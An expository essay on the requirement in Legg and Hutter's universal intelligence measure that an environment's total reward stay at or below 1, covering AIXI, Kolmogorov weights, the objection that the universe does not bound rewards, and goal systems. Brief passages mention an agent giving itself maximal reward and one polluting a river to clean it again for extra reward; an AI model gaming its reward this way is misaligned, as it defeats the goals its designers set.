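# The bounded-reward objection to AIXI

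## AIXI, universal intelligence and the requirement of a bounded reward total

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It defines how a system with unlimited computing power would act in a world it knows nothing about in advance, except that some computer program could describe that world. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it from the late 1990s onward. No computer can carry out the calculation that defines AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg later used the same mathematics to define a measure they named universal intelligence, which gives any agent a single score based on how much reward it collects across a vast range of environments.

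To keep that number finite, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward over an unending interaction can never exceed 1. Critics called this condition unrealistic, since an agent's rewards in the real universe need not stay under a limit. Whether they are right depends on the condition's purpose and on whether it is part of AIXI or of the universal intelligence measure.

### The agent and its environment

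Both constructions use the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing the next action based on the history of actions, observations and rewards so far. The environment, written μ, determines the probability of each possible observation and reward given that history and the latest action. The framework does not restrict how the agent or the environment works internally. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, so a task such as winning at chess or landing an aeroplane is specified by what the environment rewards.

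*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a gambling game called the Two Coins Game. In each step, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they land the agent guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of 1 dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The action is the guess, and the observation is how the coins landed. With fair coins, exactly one head shows half the time, while no heads and two heads each show a quarter of the time, so the best policy always guesses 1 and earns 0.5 dollars per step on average.

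If the coins are biased, the best guess can change. When each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads have probability p² and one head has probability 2p(1−p), so guessing 2 becomes the better choice once p exceeds two thirds. The agent isn't told p, so a good agent has to play, keep count, and switch its guess when the count justifies it.

Every reward in this game lies between 0 and 1, and Legg and Hutter impose that per-step bound on all their environments. The dispute is about the reward total, the undiscounted sum of all rewards over an unending interaction, which the per-step bound does not limit. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses 1 has an expected total of 50 after 100 steps and 500,000 after a million, and the expected total keeps growing as long as the game continues.

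### Complexity as a weight

An agent in an unknown environment has to consider many hypotheses about what that environment is, and a measure of general intelligence has to combine results from many environments. Infinitely many environments are computable, meaning that a program can calculate their probabilities, so they cannot all have the same weight. AIXI and universal intelligence both give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

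The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion random bits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string. K depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, but moving to a different machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other.

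For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ's number in a numbered list of all environments. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), explains why the size of the number would not be a good measure of complexity. The number 2^1000 is enormous but very easy to describe, whereas a number made of 100 random bits is far smaller but has no short description.

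Each environment then gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has weight 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has weight just under a millionth. The weight equals the probability of producing the shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit. The reference machine reads programs in a format where no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. Every computable environment has a positive weight because its shortest program has finite length.

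### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows its environment μ and has a fixed lifetime of m steps. The agent's best policy maximises the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ, where rₖ is the reward in step k. Brute-force search can find this policy, though the search is immense. It lists every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to step m, then works backwards from the end. At each step, it calculates the value of each action by averaging over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities, and keeps the action with the highest value.

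Hutter uses chess to show why it matters that an agent looks all the way to the end. The environment is a series of chess games, with a reward of 1 for each win and no reward in between. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play very bad chess.

AIXI covers the case in which the agent does not know μ. Hutter replaces μ in the calculation with a mixture, ξ, of all computable environments, each weighted by its 2^(−K). (Strictly, the mixture also includes some environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) The mixture assigns an observation the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual environments give it. AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward under ξ.

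AIXI needs no separate learning procedure. In the Two Coins Game, ξ contains a version with fair coins, versions with every computable bias, and more complicated versions, such as those in which the bias reverses at step 1,000. Suppose both coins come up heads in 45 of the first 50 steps. The fair-coin version assigned that history a minute probability, so its share of the mixture falls sharply, and versions with a strong bias towards heads come to dominate. The guess that maximises expected reward is now 2. Versions with the same bias but a reversal at step 1,000 fit the history just as well, but they carry less weight because they need longer programs.

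Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lists AIXI's ingredients by their originators: Ockham for preferring simplicity, Epicurus for keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, Turing for computation, Bayes for revising weights on new evidence, Solomonoff for the universal mixture, Kolmogorov for the complexity measure and Bellman for planning ahead.

Hutter's definition of AIXI includes a finite lifetime m. His main reason for making it finite is that the best policy may not converge as m grows without limit. For example, the best first action may keep changing as the lifetime increases from 1,000 steps to 2,000 and beyond. Legg's thesis defines AIXI without a lifetime. It multiplies the rewards of successive steps by discount weights γ₁, γ₂, … whose sum is finite, "to avoid infinite weighted sums". The lifetime and the discount weights each keep reward totals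 finite without restricting the environments.

### Why a plain sum of rewards fails

Without a lifetime or a discount sequence, the total reward of an unending interaction can be infinite. Suppose an environment has two buttons, where button A gives a reward of 1 per step and button B gives 0.5. After n steps, an agent that always presses A has n and an agent that always presses B has n/2, so A is better, and the gap grows with every step. But both totals are infinite, so comparing them does not rank A above B. The total is also infinite for an agent that presses B for a million steps before trying A. With a lifetime of 100 steps, the totals for A and B are 100 and 50, so A ranks higher.

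The problem gets worse when a measure adds up results from many environments. The two-button environment has a short program and therefore a positive weight, and however small that weight is, multiplying it by an infinite total gives infinity. Any agent that presses some button in every step would therefore have an infinite overall score, whatever it did in other environments. The same happens in the Two Coins Game, where even an agent that guesses at random wins a third of the time on average, so its winnings grow by an average of a third of a dollar per step without limit. If the sum includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 per step no matter what the agent does, every policy scores infinity, and AIXI ties with a random agent. The per-step bound doesn't prevent this, since all of these environments obey it.

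A plain sum also leaves open how to compare reward now with reward later. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per step, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 steps. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards deserve, and comparing the plain sums can't settle this because both are infinite.

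Comparing agents only in the long run can also miss a lasting difference in total reward, as an earlier example shows. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, consider an environment whose reward equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. One agent always acts at random. Another chooses 0 for 100 steps, chooses 1 until step 5,000, and then acts at random. The random agent does better early on, the second agent does better in the middle, and Legg and Hutter count them as equally successful in the limit. But by step 5,000 the second agent has a total reward of 4,900, compared with an expected 2,500 for the random agent, and the expected difference remains 2,400 from then on.

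### A total of at most 1

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is geometric discounting, which multiplies the rewards of successive steps by γ, γ², γ³ and so on, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter point out that discounting both makes the sum finite and sets a time preference, which is how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one. They object that γ remains a free parameter. An agent that does well under one value of γ may do badly under another, so discounting would give a family of intelligence measures instead of the single measure they wanted.

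Their solution is to move both jobs into the environment. They require that the reward total can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does, and they call an environment that satisfies this reward-summable. The value of a policy π in such an environment is then just its expected reward total, with no discounting:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

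Legg and Hutter describe the time preference as already factored into the rewards, whose sizes determine how much each step matters. In a version of the two-button environment where button A gives a reward of 2^(−k) in step k and button B gives half as much, always pressing A yields 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 and always pressing B yields 1/2. The totals therefore rank the buttons correctly, and half of the available reward comes in step 1. A different reward-summable environment might give nothing for 1,000 steps and then a single reward of 1, which would put all the weight on patience.

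Legg goes further in his thesis and argues that, because the measure includes every reward-summable environment, it in effect represents every possible time preference. This is true except for a preference that values every step of an unending future equally, because equal positive rewards, however small, eventually add up to more than the allowed total of 1.

Reward-summable environments can still require foresight. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there in step k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing in step k gives no reward, but the agent slides down in step k+1 and receives 2^(−(k+1)). An agent that considers only the next reward always rests and receives a total of 1/16, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs at every opportunity and receives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

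In their 2006 report, Legg and Hutter allowed only finitely many different reward values, so that an agent could not receive unlimited information in a single step. If the total reward is also bounded, only finitely many steps can have a positive reward. For example, if the total is at most 1 and the smallest positive reward is 0.01, at most 100 steps can have a positive reward. The rule therefore excludes rewards that keep halving forever, since they need infinitely many values.

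### The universal intelligence measure

With value and weight both in place, the definition of universal intelligence is short:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

A policy's score Υ is the sum, over all computable reward-summable environments μ, of its value in μ multiplied by the weight of μ. Each value lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

To illustrate the weights, suppose the modified two-button environment has K = 10 and the slide has K = 12, so that the buttons weigh four times as much. In units of the slide's weight, an agent that presses A and always rests on the slide earns 4 × 1 + 1/16, or about 4.06. An agent that presses B and always climbs earns 4 × 1/2 + 1/3, or about 2.33. Compared with the first agent, the second loses 2 units by pressing B and gains only about 0.27 by climbing.

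Legg concludes that an agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… gets a higher Υ than Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Deep Blue could only play chess, and chess needs a much longer program than those sequences do, so chess gets less weight in Υ. Legg concedes that this result is counterintuitive, but replies that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of zeros.

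Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every object. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition of intelligence and leave a practical test to later work.

### Where the requirement sits

The bound on the reward total is a requirement of the universal intelligence measure Υ, not of AIXI as Hutter defined it or of the discounted version in the earlier chapters of Legg's thesis. Those chapters discuss an environment that violates the bound, called Heaven and Hell, in which the agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful rewards for ever and the other to no reward ever again. If heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, its reward total is infinite. AIXI can still plan for this environment because the lifetime or the discount sequence keeps the quantity it maximises finite.

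AIXI and Υ are easy to confuse because they are closely related. Υ derives from an ordering of agents by intelligence that Hutter based on AIXI's equations. Υ(π) is a weighted sum of π's expected values in all the reward-summable environments, so it is also the value of π under a single mixture of those environments, as Legg and Hutter noted in 2006. Maximising Υ therefore means maximising expected reward under a universal mixture, which is almost word for word the definition of AIXI. The 2007 paper calls AIXI the agent with the highest possible Υ.

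Legg's thesis is more careful. It notes that AIXI has discount parameters and the measure has none, so the two match only if AIXI is modified to drop discounting and work over reward-bounded environments. The measure is then "in some sense the dual" of the agent, and this modified AIXI has the highest Υ by construction.

A critic who rejects the bound on total reward has an argument against Υ and against the undiscounted AIXI that maximises it. To argue against the original AIXI, the same critic would have to attack its finite lifetime, or the discount sequence that Legg replaced that lifetime with.

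## The objection: the universe is not built to keep rewards bounded

Legg and Hutter raise the objection themselves. The designer of an artificial game such as chess can make it satisfy any condition, including a bound on total reward. But an environment can also be the whole universe in which the agent lives, and they grant that it seems unreasonable to expect a universe to satisfy such a bound.

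Even a game usually needs some adjustment to satisfy the bound. Hutter's series of chess games gives a reward of 1 for every win, so the total reward has no limit. To bound it, a designer would have to shrink the reward from game to game. Legg does this for a small test environment in his thesis. The agent chooses "up" or "down" in each step, and in step k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from the previous one. Legg notes that he chose the shrinking reward to satisfy the bound.

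An earlier chapter of the thesis does not impose the bound and describes a task closer to ordinary work. The agent sees a patient's medical measurements and has to name the disease, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If one step in ten requires a diagnosis, an agent that is always right can expect a total reward of 100 after 1,000 steps, and the total keeps growing. A designer could also rewrite this task to keep the total bounded, but the universe has no designer who could do the same.

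### Three versions of the passage

In their technical report of April 2006, Legg and Hutter raise the objection midway through their definition, saying it "may seem" to be a philosophical problem. They reply that the argument is flawed because a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the world's state, and a separate goal system could make that interpretation and keep the reward within the bound. The report discusses discounting only as an alternative that the bound makes unnecessary. In their reply, Legg and Hutter mention "an easily implemented constraint" on how the environment generates rewards but don't say what it might be.

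Legg and Hutter submitted the journal article in September 2006, and it appeared online in November 2007. By then they had presented the work on posters at several conferences and in a half-hour talk. The article now lists the objection among common criticisms, under a heading that calls the assumption unrealistic, and no longer uses the word "flaw". The reasoning is much the same, except for a new last sentence suggesting geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to bound an environment's total reward. (Harmonic discounting, in their usage, divides the reward of step k by k².) Legg's thesis of June 2008 repeats the sentence but names only geometric discounting.

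These small edits change the kind of answer the passage gives. In the 2006 version, the objection rests on a confusion about what reward is, and clearing that up is enough to answer it. The later versions add a method for keeping the total reward down, which is useful only if the rewards might otherwise exceed the bound.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection looks like this:

1. The environments that the measure admits should include the world the agent lives in.
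2. Nothing in that world keeps the agent's reward total under 1.
3. So the requirement excludes the environment that matters most.

The conclusion does not quite follow, since total reward can stay under a limit even if nothing enforces it. But the critic only needs to show that one possible policy would exceed the bound, because a reward-summable environment has to respect the bound whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent collects a total reward of 0.3 over its whole existence, but a different policy would have collected 5 in the same world. That world fails the requirement, even though the agent's own total never came near the bound of 1.

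### Does the measure have to include our world?

One could reply that a measure of intelligence is a kind of test, and that whoever sets a test may choose its tasks, just as a driving examiner may choose which roads to use.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's stated aim. Legg describes universal intelligence as more of a definition than a test, and defends the distinction by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularities, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern. Legg concludes that the definition should be as strong and clean as possible, and that any compromises should be made in the tests. By that standard, restricting the environments needs a better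 justification than the examiner's freedom to choose them.

Legg and Hutter also hold a rival definition of intelligence to this standard. W. D. Smith proposed a definition based on problems in the class P, roughly those a computer can still solve in a reasonable time as they get bigger. Legg and Hutter accept that this restriction might make practical sense, but they do not see why it should be part of "the very definition of intelligence". A critic could say the same about the requirement that total reward be bounded. Legg and Hutter also want the space of environments to be as large as possible, and in the 2006 report they say that an environment could be a large, complex world in which the agent exists, or something as narrow as tic-tac-toe. So it is hard to see how they could reject the premise that our world should be included.

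Leaving our world out may do little damage to the measure. Suppose the shortest program for our universe, including the rule that assigns the agent its rewards, is 500 bits long. Its weight in Υ is then 2^(−500), which is less than 10^(−150). If the agent's value there were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as it is in the other environments, adding our universe to the sum would change the agent's score by less than 10^(−150). Simple environments determine almost all of the score, even though our world may matter most to the agent.

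The exclusion is much more serious for an agent that has to act in our world. Hutter presents AIXI as a mathematical model of a super intelligent agent, and such an agent can't choose which world it is in. Take the modified AIXI that maximises Υ, whose mixture contains only reward-summable environments. Once it has collected 0.9, at most 0.1 remains in every environment in the mixture. If it then receives another 0.2, every environment in the mixture assigns its history probability zero. Updating the weights would mean dividing by zero, and the agent's rule for choosing actions no longer specifies an action. The original AIXI avoids this because its mixture also contains environments in which the rewards keep coming.

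### What "unbounded" could mean

The premise that nothing keeps the total under 1 covers several different claims, and they are not equally threatening.

A critic might mean that a single step can bring a reward of any size, which is an objection to the per-step bound rather than the bound on the total. Legg and Hutter already rule out such rewards by allowing only finitely many reward values, since a finite set has a largest member.

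A critic might instead mean that the total is infinite because modest rewards continue for ever. A constant positive reward would add up to infinity, and so can rewards that shrink towards zero. If the reward at step k is 1/k, the total is about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million, and it eventually passes any limit. But the total is infinite only if the interaction never ends. An agent that takes one step per second for a century, with a reward of at most 1 per step, can collect at most about 3.2 billion. So our universe could produce an infinite total this way only if something in it can go on acting for ever, which the objection does not establish.

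The remaining case is a total that is finite but has no known limit, which seems the natural description of a machine that will eventually break down. The choice of 1 as the bound is harmless here. Legg sets it to 1 "without loss of generality" because rewards can be rescaled. If no policy can collect more than B, dividing every reward by B brings all the totals to 1 or less. Policies keep their order within that environment, since every total is divided by the same number.

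But the division has to start with the first reward, so the designer has to know a suitable B beforehand. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and the designer, expecting it to last at most 100 steps, divides each reward by 100. If the agent lasts 1,000 steps, its total is 10. The designer could notice the problem after step 50 and divide by 10,000 from then on, which would keep the total at about 0.6. But each early reward would then count a hundred times as much as each later one, and an agent that was slow to learn would lose out only because the designer guessed wrong.

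B doesn't have to be exact, and a generous overestimate also works. Dividing by a trillion is safe for the agent that runs for a century, although its value can then never exceed 0.0032, so that world counts for less in Υ than its complexity alone would imply. The overestimate has to be a real limit, however, and there are environments for which nobody can supply one:

- An environment tosses a fair coin in each step, pays 1 for every head, and stops paying for good at the first tail. The chance of collecting at least n rewards is 2^(−n), so the expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. But a run of heads can have any length, and no divisor brings every possible total under 1.
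- An environment pays 1 per step for as long as some fixed computer program keeps running. If the program stops, its running time is the limit. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop, so even a full description of the environment may not be enough to find a B.

The coin example also shows that the requirement is stricter than it needs to be. For a single environment, the formula for Υ needs only a finite expected total reward. The coin environment meets this condition, but the requirement excludes it because the rewards in a lucky run could total more than 1.

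### The other restriction on environments

Legg and Hutter also require environments to be computable, and critics call that unrealistic too. Legg and Hutter reply that no law of standard physics is incomputable in the relevant sense, and that there is no experimental evidence that such a law exists. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to compute, but they are not incomputable in principle. A quantum computer can be faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary computer could eventually compute anything that a quantum computer can. If physicists did find an incomputable process, Legg and Hutter would expect a new model of computation to follow, which could be used to define intelligence anew. Even without a new definition, a computable approximation of the universe would remain extremely accurate over a huge range of situations.

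They defend the bounded total by arguing that the universe contains no rewards until something interprets its state. They never make the comparable argument that the rewards of agents in our universe have been found to stay under a limit, so this different type of defence has to be judged separately.

It would be hard to copy the argument from evidence anyway. Every observed history is finite, so its reward total is finite, and no amount of observation can show that a total is infinite. The same observations can't show that the total will stay under any particular limit either. (They can refute a limit, by exceeding it.)

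The argument from approximation only partly carries over. A world that gives a reward of 1 per step forever can be approximated by one that gives 0.001 per step for 1,000 steps and then nothing. Apart from the scale, the approximation is perfect for 1,000 steps and completely wrong after that. A longer approximation postpones the failure, which may be good enough for an agent with a short life, but it doesn't help determine how an agent that lives forever should behave.

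### The objection on LessWrong

Alex Altair restated the objection on the forum LessWrong in September 2012, in a short post called *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*. Altair likes the measure and proposes several changes, including removing the bound on total reward. Altair calls the bound "a constraint that does not reflect reality", and possibly an infinitely important one.

The bound came in with the measure, so the post is wrong to attribute it to AIXI and say that the measure inherits it. The post's remark about infinite importance makes the objection much stronger than a complaint about realism. If every total reward has a limit, an agent loses at most a limited amount by ignoring a world. But if some worlds offer an infinite total, a measure that leaves them out may omit infinitely more reward than it counts. This argument depends on totals that are actually infinite, and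 a finite total with an unknown limit would not support it.

A commenter replied that without a bound "you might end up comparing infinities". This is a fair account of why Legg and Hutter wanted a bound, and anyone who drops the bound needs another way to rank policies. But it doesn't answer Altair's point about reality, because a mathematically convenient condition can still be false of our world. The commenter also guessed that AIXI's designers preferred a fixed horizon to exponential discounting so that each candidate program would only have to run for a finite time, but Hutter was mainly concerned with whether the best policy converges, not with running time.

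Altair also objected that the measure tests agents on all possible programs, including ones known to be inconsistent with our universe. Altair suggested first updating the weights on data from our universe to find out how powerful an agent would be in it. The reply in the comments was that the agent is supposed to do this itself. AIXI does revise its own weights as it learns, but the weights in Υ stay fixed whatever the agent observes. Altair's change would give most of the weight in the score to our world, or worlds very like it. The bound would then affect the measure far more, since excluding our world would remove a large part of the sum instead of a term smaller than 10^(−150).

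## Reward as an interpretation of the state of the world

Legg and Hutter reply to the second step of the objection, that nothing in our world keeps an agent's total reward under 1. Physics determines what happens but not how much reward an agent gets for it, so two agents in the same room could get very different rewards from the same events. The world itself doesn't need to keep the total under 1 if whatever interprets its state as reward does.

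### Three parts instead of two

In humans, the interpretation happens inside the body. In Legg and Hutter's example, a person who touches something hot feels pain, which is internal even though the heat is external. Legg and Hutter still decide against making reward part of the agent, because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum at every step.

The framework they consider most accurate has three parts: the agent, the world, and a goal system that reads the world's state and issues the agent's reward. The bound on total reward is then a constraint on the goal system.

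Standard reinforcement learning also places reward outside the agent. Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The environment in this sense includes a robot's motors and sensors, and even rewards computed in a brain or an onboard chip. Pain can therefore arise inside a person's body and still be external to the agent. But this framework does not separate the reward computation from the rest of the environment. Legg and Hutter's reply needs to distinguish the world from the goal system, because they want to restrict only one of the two.

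### Folding the goal system into the environment

Legg and Hutter describe the three parts briefly in prose. They then return to two parts, remarking that for their purposes it is enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment. In symbols, this can be written as follows:

The world, written ν, works like an environment except that it produces only observations, not rewards. The goal system, written g, takes the history hₖ of all actions and observations up to step k and returns the reward rₖ = g(hₖ), a number between 0 and 1. Its one further obligation is that along every possible history

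g(h₁) + g(h₂) + g(h₃) + … ≤ 1

The pair then defines a single environment μ:

μ(oₖ, rₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ) = ν(oₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ) if rₖ = g(hₖ), and 0 otherwise

Here aₖ and oₖ are the action and the observation in step k. The agent still receives an observation and a reward in each step. Because g satisfies the bound along every history, μ is reward-summable for any ν. If one program computes ν and another computes g, a short extra program can combine them to compute μ. So μ is also computable, and its complexity K(μ) is at most K(ν) + K(g) plus a fixed number of bits.

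In the Two Coins Game, the world tosses the coins and reports the number of heads, and the goal system compares that number with the agent's guess. Legg and Hutter's version gives a reward of 1 for every match. A second goal system could give 2^(−k) for a match in step k. A third could give 1 the first time the agent guesses right ten times in a row, and nothing after that. The coins behave the same way in all three cases, but only the first goal system violates the bound.

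A designer can also cap the total reward that any goal system gives. For example, the system might give 0.01 per match until the total reaches 1, and nothing after that. This enforces the bound in any world and for any policy, and it may be the sort of easily implemented constraint that Legg and Hutter had in mind. However, after the hundredth match, nothing the agent does affects its reward.

So the requirement excludes some pairs of a world and a goal, but it doesn't exclude any physical world outright, and our universe satisfies it when paired with certain goals. If the agent's goal system respects the bound, the breakdown described earlier, in which an agent that has collected 0.9 receives another 0.2, cannot happen. This is a good answer to the objection that our universe violates the requirement, but it leaves open whether a particular goal is excluded.

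### Which goals fit

Legg and Hutter do not work out which goals a bounded total reward can express. The derivation below uses only their definitions, but it is not theirs.

Let U(h) be the agent's success after history h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that success starts at 0 and never falls. In each step, let the goal system pay the increase:

rₖ = U(hₖ) − U(hₖ₋₁)

No reward is negative, because U never falls. The rewards of the first n steps add up to U(hₙ), which is at most 1, because everything except the last term cancels. An agent that maximises its expected total reward therefore maximises its expected eventual success.

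Suppose the goal is to solve as many of 100 listed mathematical problems as possible. A solved problem stays solved, so each solution can raise U by 0.01 and earn a reward of 0.01. If the goal is instead to reach the South Pole once, the agent can receive a single reward of 1 on arrival.

The derivation also works in reverse. For any goal system that respects the bound, success can be defined as the reward collected so far, which never falls and never exceeds 1. The goals that fit are therefore exactly those for which success never decreases and has an upper limit.

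Legg and Hutter's requirement that rewards take only finitely many values adds almost nothing to this restriction. If U rises in ever smaller amounts, the goal system can round it down to the nearest multiple of 0.001 and give each increase in the rounded value as a reward. All rewards are then multiples of 0.001, and a policy that is best for the rounded value comes within 0.001 of the best possible U.

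No reward, bounded or not, can express every goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) specifies the implicit requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one consequence, which is that a reward cannot represent two outcomes as incomparable, since it puts every outcome on a single scale. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) adds that for Markovian preferences, which depend on the present state and not on how the agent reached it, a plain sum of rewards suffices only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. The goal system g is less restricted in this respect because it can read the whole history, but it still cannot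 represent outcomes as incomparable. These limits are not an objection to the bound in particular, since a goal system that exceeded the bound would face them too.

### Goals without a ceiling

A lighthouse keeper might have a goal that counts one unit of success for every step in which the lamp is lit, forever. Total success never falls, but it has no upper limit, so dividing it by a constant can't make it bounded.

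The goal system could squash the total instead. If T is the number of units so far, let U = T/(1 + T). This is 0 when T is 0, 1/2 when T is 1, about 0.91 when T is 10 and about 0.97 when T is 30, and it never reaches 1 for any finite T. Paying the increases in U makes the nth unit worth 1/(n(n+1)), so the first earns 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. A larger T always gives a larger U, so if each policy leads to a finite total for certain, squashing keeps the policies in order. (If two policies both have infinite totals, both get 1, even if one lights the lamp twice as often.)

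Uncertain totals are another matter. Compare a sure total of 10 with a 50% chance of 30 and otherwise nothing:

| | Sure 10 | 50% chance of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 10 | 15 |
| Expected squashed total | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The gamble is better than a sure 10 before squashing and much worse after it. With plain totals, the gamble wins if the chance of getting 30 exceeds one third, but with squashed totals that chance has to exceed about 94%. Even a 90% chance of a trillion loses to a sure 10, because a trillion squashes to less than 1, so a 90% chance of it is worth less than 0.9, which is below the squashed value of 10.

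A different squashing function would change these figures but could not remove the problem. Suppose some function U, with U(0) = 0, kept all gambles in their original order. A sure 10 and an even chance of 20 or nothing have the same expected total, so U(20) would have to be twice U(10). By the same reasoning, U(40) would be twice U(20), and so on. The values would keep doubling and eventually exceed the bound of 1.

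This matters for AIXI even in a world without chance, since AIXI doesn't know which world it is in. Suppose it has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely hypotheses. Under both, button A leads to a total of 10. Under one, button B leads to 30, and under the other, B leads to nothing. AIXI presses B if its goal system rewards plain totals and A if it rewards squashed ones. Some people might prefer the squashed version, since with it AIXI at least never risks a good outcome for a remote chance of an enormous one. But the measure cannot express the goal of a critic who holds that every lit step should count equally, and calling reward an interpretation doesn't change that.

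### When success can fall

Success at many ordinary goals can be lost. Suppose the goal is a clean river, with cleanliness measured from 0 to 1. Cleanliness rises from 0 to 0.6, drops to 0.2 after a spill, and recovers to 0.7. Rewarding every change gives 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5, which add up to the final 0.7. Omitting the negative reward would raise the total to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which exceeds the bound, and would let an agent collect more reward by polluting the river and cleaning it again.

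Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the measure to rewards between −1 and 1. They admit any computable environment in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. This condition limits the expected total rather than every possible total, so it would admit the environment that stops giving rewards at the first tail. Υ can now be negative, which they accept, since they hold that an agent that reliably extracts punishments should have a negative intelligence level.

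Negative rewards create a problem that Legg and Hutter's version does not have, because a sum of non-negative rewards always has a value, even if that value is infinite. If an environment alternates rewards of 1 and −1, the running total switches between two numbers forever, and Alexander and Hutter note that no agent has a defined value there. The same problem arises with the river if some policy could pollute and clean it forever, because the policy's total reward would never settle. The condition has to hold for every agent, so that one policy is enough to exclude the environment.

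Goals of this kind can be expressed without negative rewards if they are changed slightly. The goal system could measure the river's cleanliness once, on day 100, and give that value as a single reward. It could also reward the average over the 100 days by giving each day's cleanliness divided by 100. If cleanliness is 0.8 on the first day and falls to 0.3 on the second, the rewards are 0.008 and 0.003. A worse day then adds less reward instead of subtracting any, and the total is the average, which cannot exceed 1. A goal that concerns only how the river ends up, with no deadline, cannot be expressed in this way, because a later spill could always undo what the agent has achieved.

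### What the goal system can see

The goal system in the formulas above takes the history of actions and observations as input, whereas Legg and Hutter's takes the state of the world, which may include things the agent never observes.

Suppose a switch controls a lamp in a locked room, the agent doesn't know which position turns it on, and the goal is to have the lamp lit. A goal system limited to the agent's observations can't determine whether the lamp is on, but one with access to the lamp's state might give a reward of 0.01 for each of the next 100 steps in which the lamp is lit. The folding still works, with the lamp as part of the hidden state of μ. The agent can find the right position within a couple of steps by trying the switch and noting the reward, which gives it information about a part of the world it can't observe.

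In a simulation, the program that runs the world can easily give the goal system the world's complete state. In our universe, the goal system must be a physical object with its own sensors, and some of what matters will be hidden from it too. A commenter on *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* made the related point that preferences concern states of the world that the agent generally cannot fully access.

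The restriction on goals is also tighter than it first appeared, because the goal system perceives the world imperfectly. A solved problem stays solved, but the system may give the 0.01 reward for a proof that later turns out to contain an error, and it can't take the reward back without giving a negative one. It could wait until it was certain the goal had been achieved, but for some goals it might never be certain.

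Some papers define goals that depend on more than the agent's observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines the goal on a model of the environment, which the agent has to learn from its observations and actions. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent does not perceive the reward, but it can estimate the reward at any moment through an experiment, which may be costly. In the lamp example, the experiment might be paying someone to unlock the door and look.

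Hidden states are a serious problem for building a goal system for our universe. They are less of a problem for the bound on reward, because a goal system that can't observe the world well may reward the wrong things but can still keep every reward from exceeding 1.

### Where the zero lies

If reward is an interpretation, the choice of numbers should be partly arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it usually is. When discount weights sum to 1 and the interaction never ends, lowering every reward by 0.6 lowers every policy's value by 0.6, so the best policy stays the same.

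AIXI is an exception because of the hypotheses in its mixture. Some programs produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI's mixture has to include them as hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it will receive no more observations and take no more actions.

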